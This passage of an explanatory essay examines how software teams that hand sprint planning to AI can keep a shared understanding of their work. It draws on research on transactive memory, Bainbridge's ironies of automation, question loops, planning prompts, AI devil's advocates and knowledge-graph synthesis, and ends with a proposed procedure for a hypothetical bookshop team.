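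Such a decline could also happen without AI. In *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems*, Anderson and Lewis (2005) simulated groups in which people learn by doing, knowledge goes out of date and the group loses knowledge when employees leave. In their model, developing a transactive memory could itself make people too specialised and reduce their later productivity. In the new simulation, AI speeds up this specialisation. In his column, Anderson adds a second mechanism, in which AI takes over tasks that used to build and maintain shared knowledge. Handing sprint planning to AI is closer to this mechanism than to specialisation.

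The figures follow from the simulation's assumptions and are not measurements of real teams. The assumption that AI helps workers learn their own jobs faster looks doubtful for programming. Oertel and colleagues found that developers were worse at finding bugs in code they had produced with a chatbot than in code they had written by hand. If AI weakens individual learning as well, the simulated teams' early gains may be too large.

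The decline also doesn't mean the team would have been better off without AI. Productivity was still three times its starting level after the fall. The summary reports that the peak was higher than teams could reach without AI, but it gives no figure for a team without AI three years later.

### What if AI rarely fails?

All of this may matter less as AI improves. If the chance of a disruption falls to 5%, the 3.3 hours of extra recovery time adds an average of ten minutes per sprint, while delegating still saves 85 minutes. Recovery would have to take more than 28 extra hours before planning together saved time overall. A better AI might also revise the plan itself when something changes, and explain any part of it on request.

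People have often worried about losing abilities to tools. Kallel and El Louadi recall Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and later fears about printing and the internet. They think this history should make people more sceptical of new alarms, but they accept that AI, unlike those tools, can replace reasoning itself.

Better AI also prevents only some disruptions. It may make fewer mistakes in its plans, but it will not make clients change their minds less often. The client at Vierra, for example, asked for a change because of a worry about a software licence.

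Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made a more basic objection, which is that rarer failures can be harder for people to handle. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gives several reasons why people then struggle:

- **Skills fade without use.** An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may be inexperienced again. Yet something is usually wrong when operators have to take over, so they need more skill than usual.
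- **People learn how a process behaves by running it and seeing the results.** Classroom teaching does not replace this.
- **Operators need a current picture of the process.** Some came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking manual control to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this.
- **People are bad at watching for rare events.** Even highly motivated people can't do it effectively for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

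A developer who has approved AI-written plans every two weeks for a year could be in a similar position when the payment system fails, because she has seen every plan but has never had to work out why the tasks depend on each other.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training". She also mentions a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills gained by running plants manually, which later generations could not be expected to have. A firm that starts using AI with experienced staff may therefore underestimate the risk for years.

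Bainbridge's argument implies that the extra recovery time in the break-even rule, r, may rise as the chance of disruption, p, falls. If disruptions fell from 50% of sprints to 10% but the extra recovery time grew from 3.3 hours to 16.5, the average loss would still be 1.65 hours per sprint, more than the 1.42 hours saved.

Recovery time has a limit, though, because the team could always study the project again from scratch. If that took 30 hours, delegating would be worthwhile when the chance of a disruption was below about 5%, unless the delay itself did serious harm. Nobody has measured how quickly recovery time rises in teams that delegate their planning, so it is unclear whether delegating is worthwhile overall.

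The research Bainbridge reviews is mixed. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots with an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was handling those conditions. The pilots reported planning more deeply in emergencies involving the aircraft itself, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that the ironies of automation remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Case studies can show that a problem still exists, but not how often it outweighs the benefits of automation.

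### Facts that decide the matter

Bainbridge does not think people always have to be ready to take over. When shutting a process down is simple and cheap, she recommends doing it automatically. The response also has to be automatic when a failure happens within seconds, because people can't react in time. Human understanding matters most when the process must continue and people have time to act.

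For a team that delegates its planning, the answer depends on facts like these:

| | Understanding matters less if | Understanding matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of disruptions | Most come from AI mistakes that are becoming rarer | Clients and suppliers keep changing things |
| Who can respond | AI can revise the plan and carry out the changes | People have to supply missing facts or make the decision |
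| Stopping | The team can pause or undo the work cheaply | Work must continue, or the harm is permanent |
| Catching up | A few hours of reading are enough | It takes weeks, or the people who knew have left |

Some evidence supports the first row. Argote and Ren (2012) describe a simulation by Ren and colleagues in which transactive memory was more valuable when problems changed and knowledge became obsolete than when problems stayed the same. This agrees with the tank experiment, in which mental models predicted performance more strongly in new environments.

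The bookshop team's position could change during a single project. If a fault charges customers twice while the old payment provider is still available, the team can switch back to that provider and spend a day studying the code. Once the old provider's contract has ended, the team has to fix the fault while the shop is losing money and trust, and reading the plan for the first time will take too long.

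A firm can use its own records to estimate how often its plans change. But it learns how long people take to recover only when something goes wrong or when it runs a test. As the AI becomes more reliable, the firm has fewer chances to learn this from ordinary work.

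## How can a team delegate work and still understand it together?

A team that has AI write its plans could try to keep up by reading a shared file that records every decision and the reason for it. A tester could later look up why the plan leaves refunds until last, and the team wouldn't need a long planning meeting. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could work from the same file.

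*Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin et al., Microsoft Research, 2026) describes three teams that relied on shared files to different degrees.

### What the files held and what they left out

One small scientific team analyses large biological datasets, and its members are rarely in the same place. They kept their slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared repository that both people and agents could read. They also wrote specifications, which set out a study's questions, constraints, terms and decisions for agents to follow when writing code. With this material, agents could make connections between studies, and members found it easier to keep track of each other's work.

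However, members did not always check the repository for updates, and agents did not reliably bring up relevant earlier work. The gaps were clearest when one specialist passed work to another. A colleague receiving agent-written code could see what the analysis did, but often not why the team wanted it done that way or what was still uncertain.

A machine-learning research team working in two-week sprints listed outcomes, priorities and finished work on its review slides, but rarely wrote down the options it had rejected or the trade-offs it had weighed. Only the people who had been at the meeting knew this reasoning, and the team lost it when they forgot or left. Someone who missed a meeting would usually ask a colleague, and that conversation left no record either.

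Members of this team often thought they were pursuing the same goal but understood its priorities differently, and they did not notice until the next meeting. They said agents could make the problem worse, because the additional code and analysis widened the gap between what the team produced and what any one person understood. For example, a developer who can study 300 lines of her colleagues' code a day can follow half of it if they produce 600 lines, but only a sixth if agents raise that to 1,800.

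Lindley and colleagues also studied their own team. Their repository, which they call the Assembly, held their goals, specifications, instructions for agents and transcripts of all 186 meetings. The transcripts presumably contained many of the reasons for their decisions. But agents consulted the goals and specifications first, and these often were not updated as the team's thinking developed in meetings. The shared record left out individual members' conversations with agents, and it held so much material that people found it hard to tell what an agent was working from.

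Even a nearly complete record can fail, because people and agents may not find the part that matters. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents files of background information made them more expensive to run and did not generally improve their success at tasks.

These small, qualitative cases are good evidence of how shared files can fail, but not of how often they do. The scientific study followed four people and the machine-learning study seven, and in the third case the researchers were describing their own habits. They also used AI to help analyse the interviews. Members of one team reported the widening gap between output and understanding, but nobody measured it. There was no comparison with similar teams that worked without agents.

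### When a record goes out of date

A goal can stay in a file unchanged after the team has dropped it. Lindley and colleagues therefore recommend that, before relying on a written plan, people check whether it is current, whether later work has replaced it and how far the rest of the team accepts it.

"Refunds last" in the bookshop's backlog is one example, because it stops making sense once the client signs the contract. An agent that reads it after that will probably still follow it unless the entry includes the reason for putting refunds last.

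Recording every exchange would take too much time to write and read. Lindley and colleagues suggest keeping the reasons people would need later to judge a decision. They also suggest that teams check their understanding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to act on a plan that may be out of date and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. For the bookshop, cancelling the old payment provider's contract would be such a moment. This advice is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested it on a team.

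Agents could also pass on the reasons. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) proposes a system in which each employee's AI assistant stores the reasoning that comes up while the two work together, and other people's assistants can ask for it. If the tester wanted to know why the shop keeps a book reserved for ten minutes, her assistant could get the answer from the server developer's assistant, along with his name. She would learn the reason and who knew it without interrupting him.

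But he would learn nothing about her work in return. The system can also capture only what people express while using an AI, and much of the scientific team's reasoning came up when members talked to each other. Sundaresan has built a prototype but has not measured its benefits.

### One question at a time

The scientific team also used agents to start conversations. In what its members called a question loop, an agent asks the team about its plan before doing any work. At the bookshop, a loop might go like this:

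1. The six give an agent the client's email, the existing code and the payment provider's manual.
2. The agent asks one specific question, such as whether the shop should keep a book reserved after the provider refuses a card.
3. The members discuss the question and settle on an answer.
4. The agent asks the next question, for example how long to keep the book, and continues until the main choices are clear.
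5. It writes the answers into a specification. The team checks this, and only then does the agent start on the code.

The scientists described their routine as "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on". They often gathered around one screen and argued about the answers. In one session, three members gave three different answers to the same question. Members said they left these sessions with a common language and a clearer idea of where the work stood.

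The tester's question about refused cards had a similar effect in the bookshop's planning meeting, but only because she happened to ask it. A question loop makes asking part of the routine. The team may have to tell the AI explicitly to ask questions, because AI systems tend not to check what people mean. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that language models writing turns in a conversation did less than people to establish common ground and seemed to write as if it already existed. If the team simply asks for a backlog, a chatbot may pick one meaning of "failed payment" and write the tasks accordingly.

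Some further evidence supports having AI ask questions. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), Xu and colleagues compared AI that asked people questions with AI that produced output for them to review. People who got questions spent more time generating and revising, and felt more confident in the process. They also reflected more on the underlying problem than people without AI, and their solutions were more practical.

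The three different answers show that a question from an AI can reveal a disagreement, but no team tried having a colleague ask from a good list of questions, so we can't tell whether an AI is better at this. The agent's choice of questions can also steer what the team talks about, as the AI's hints did in the puzzle experiment by Riedl and colleagues.

The benefit for the team also depends on who answers the agent's questions. The scientists' software was designed for one user at a time, so a session could easily turn into one person typing while the others commented. If the server developer answered all the questions alone, the specification might be just as detailed, but it would contain his answer about refused cards, and the page developer would not know the question had come up. Even when everyone took part, some of the disagreements and side decisions never reached the specification,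 so a colleague who missed the session could not read about them later.

### Prompts that make people plan first

A question loop is a kind of scaffold because people use the AI's questions in their own thinking. Kewenig and colleagues tested another kind in a randomised experiment with 297 people. Each person wrote two workplace briefs with help from GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid work at a client company.

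For the first brief, about half the participants got planning prompts. After they typed a request, a panel prompted them to specify their message, their reader, what they wanted the reader to do, their main objective and how much to cover. A second panel broke the task into parts and offered choices about the analysis, the structure and the issues to consider. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other participants had an ordinary chatbot beside their document. For the second brief, everyone had the ordinary chatbot.

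| | Planning prompts for the first brief | No planning prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief, from 1 to 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Remembered the topic of the first brief | 65% | 46% |
| Remembered the topic of the second brief | 54% | 38% |

The prompts improved the briefs slightly. A language model that scored the briefs without their formatting rated the first about 0.3 standard deviations higher with the prompts, and the second about 0.2 higher, even though the prompts were gone by then. Human raters read 107 of the briefs with their formatting and saw a larger benefit, with both briefs scoring more than 0.4 points higher on a four-point scale. Some of that benefit could be due to layout, since briefs written with the prompts had more headings.

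The recall results come from a survey three days later and are weak evidence that people engaged more with the work. Only 159 people answered, and they only had to name the topic. Kewenig and colleagues also accepted either topic for either brief, in case people had confused the order, so someone who remembered only the first topic could get credit for both. People with the prompts had spent 11 minutes longer on the first brief, which might be enough to explain better recall in both rows. It is also much easier to remember writing about a four-day week than to remember why a plan puts refunds last.

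When the AI came with the planning prompts, participants rated it about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. The experiment didn't test whether participants would keep using the prompts, because the researchers removed the prompts after the first brief. Kewenig and colleagues expect that people would often decline such a tool if it were optional.

Some of the habit lasted into the second brief. People who had used the planning prompts gave the AI clearer goals and broke the task down more, scoring 14.4 out of 39 on these measures, compared with 11.1 for the others. But 37% of the people who had used the prompts and 44% of the others copied much of the task description into the chat, even though the best briefs could win a £20 bonus.

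Everyone in this experiment worked alone, so it can't show whether planning prompts build shared understanding. If the bookshop's product owner fills in the panels alone, she may understand the plan better, but her five teammates will still receive a finished plan. If all six fill in the panels separately and compare their answers, they may discover that they had different goals in mind.

### Answering before the AI does

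A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. For example, software might make the user wait for its recommendation, or hide it until the user has entered a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such features reduced overreliance by getting people to engage more with AI recommendations.

Forcing functions also take effort. Kewenig and colleagues describe a later experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) in which an AI wrote plans for writing tasks. The forcing function that reduced overreliance most was not the one people found most helpful. A team that chooses tools by how helpful they feel might therefore reject the most effective one.

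Thinking first may also help people learn, though perhaps not right away. In another study that Kewenig and colleagues cite, students who had to come up with ideas before using a language model did no better at first, but they gained the most on a later task without AI. Zhi and colleagues found that people remembered more and thought more critically when they started a task without unrestricted access to AI, provided they had enough time. A developer who gets three minutes to write down her risks before a meeting may not get this benefit.

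This evidence is about individuals' judgment and memory, so it doesn't establish whether colleagues come to understand a task in the same way. But a team has another reason to try it, because six lists written before anyone sees the AI's list are more likely to include the contract that only one person knows about.

### An AI that argues

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. People often do this badly because they don't believe what they are saying or because they worry about how colleagues will react. An AI can take the role so that no member has to.

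In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a prediction alone, and then the group saw an AI model's prediction and discussed the case. The model was right on only about 56% of the cases in the experiment because the researchers had deliberately trained it on incomplete data.

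Some groups had no devil's advocate. In the others, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued either against the majority's view or against the AI model's prediction. It either posted three criticisms at the start or took part throughout and replied to what people wrote.

Only the chatbot that took part throughout and argued against the AI model clearly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points. This evidence is weak. The p-value was .047, and the researchers compared four designs on three outcomes, so one such result could easily be due to chance. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendants the AI model had been trained on. A critic would be more valuable in unfamiliar cases, where the model was usually wrong.

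Groups with this chatbot made the most accurate decisions but rated their own performance and the information they got from teammates lowest. Chiang and colleagues do not show why. If constant criticism makes teammates' information seem less reliable, people may become less willing to ask each other for it, and a team might make slightly better decisions but lose some of its transactive memory.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) looked at groups in which one member had less power. In each of 24 online groups, three people played senior employees and one played a junior. The seniors could decide whether the junior got a bonus, and different instructions led the seniors to prefer a cautious option and the junior a risky one. They discussed whom to promote or which contractor to hire, once without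 AI and once with one of two versions of a chatbot:

- One version challenged the emerging agreement after every eight messages, usually with a question. This made the atmosphere more flexible and people more satisfied.
- The other version did the same, but the junior could also send it private objections, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors took a greater part in the discussion, but felt less safe about speaking up and less satisfied.

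The groups still chose what the seniors wanted about 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so Lee and colleagues could not measure accuracy, and they did not measure shared understanding.

Having a chatbot relay objections without naming who raised them seems a poor choice for a team that has to work together afterwards. If the bookshop's tester doubts that refunds will work and the chatbot posts this as its own idea, the developer working on the payment link doesn't know whom to ask, and the team doesn't learn that the tester knows something about refunds.

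People may also stop listening to an AI critic. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said the chatbot made them feel less alone in disagreeing, while another participant "tended to ignore it" more as the discussion went on. If that can happen within one session, a chatbot that objects to every plan may have little influence after a few sprints. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

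According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), research on AI devil's advocates has concentrated on decisions with checkable answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and has not covered design teams. Planning work is different because a sprint plan can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

### Combining what each member thinks

XSynth (Li and colleagues, 2026) is the design here most directly aimed at shared mental models. It turns each member's understanding of a project into a knowledge graph, a diagram of ideas joined by lines that show how they relate, and uses AI to combine the diagrams into one.

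At the bookshop, the server developer's diagram might connect "refused card" to "put the book back on sale", and the page developer's might connect it to "second try". Combining the two diagrams lets the team see the conflict without anybody having to think of the right question. But the combined diagram contains only what people put in, so if neither developer includes refused cards, the team won't see that they disagree about them.

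Lindley and colleagues report that in an evaluation with ten design teams, members perceived stronger shared mental models. That is encouraging, but people can feel that they agree when they don't, as the machine-learning team often did. Questioning members separately would be a stronger test. It is also unknown whether teams would keep updating their diagrams during a busy project.

### A procedure for the bookshop team

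The steps below combine several of these methods. The bookshop team could use them for work where a misunderstanding would cause serious problems, such as changing the payment provider, but does not need them for routine jobs such as the velocity forecast. Nobody has tested the steps as a sequence.

| Step | What has evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before reading anything by an AI, each member writes down the main risks and what "pay as usual" includes | Forcing functions reduce overreliance | Separate lists bring out facts that only one member knows |
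| 2. An agent asks the team one question at a time, and everybody writes an answer before discussing it | A scientific team found hidden disagreement through such questions | Writing first keeps people from simply agreeing with the first speaker |
| 3. The agent drafts the backlog, and the team looks for risks it missed | The one hybrid team at Vierra did well with a similar method | The search improves members' understanding as well as the plan |
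| 4. Members raise their own doubts about the draft, and then an AI argues against it | An AI critic may make groups slightly more accurate | Members' doubts are more useful if they come first |
| 5. The team records important decisions with the reason, the person to ask and what would reopen them | Three teams lost reasons that were missing from their records or hard to find | Short entries like these stay useful |
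| 6. Two days later, each member answers three questions about the plan alone, and the team compares the answers | Researchers use separate questioning to measure shared mental models | Talking about the differences corrects them in time |

For step 5, the entry on refunds might read: "We are doing refunds last because the client has not signed the contract. Ask the product owner. Reconsider when it is signed." The entry takes half a minute to write, and an agent can use it too.

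The first five steps might take six people an hour and a half, or nine working hours in total. If something disrupts the plan in half of all sprints, the procedure has to save 18 working hours per disruption, or three per member, to make up for the time it takes through faster recovery alone. It will be easier to justify if it also prevents mistakes, as happened when the hybrid team at Vierra caught the framework conflict during planning.

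The last step takes each member about five minutes. The questions could be what refunds are waiting for, who knows the provider's error codes, and what happens to a reserved book if the connection drops. If the tester thinks refunds are waiting for the provider and everyone else says the contract, a short conversation will settle it. If all six give matching, correct answers for several sprints, the team can shorten the question session and see whether the answers get worse.
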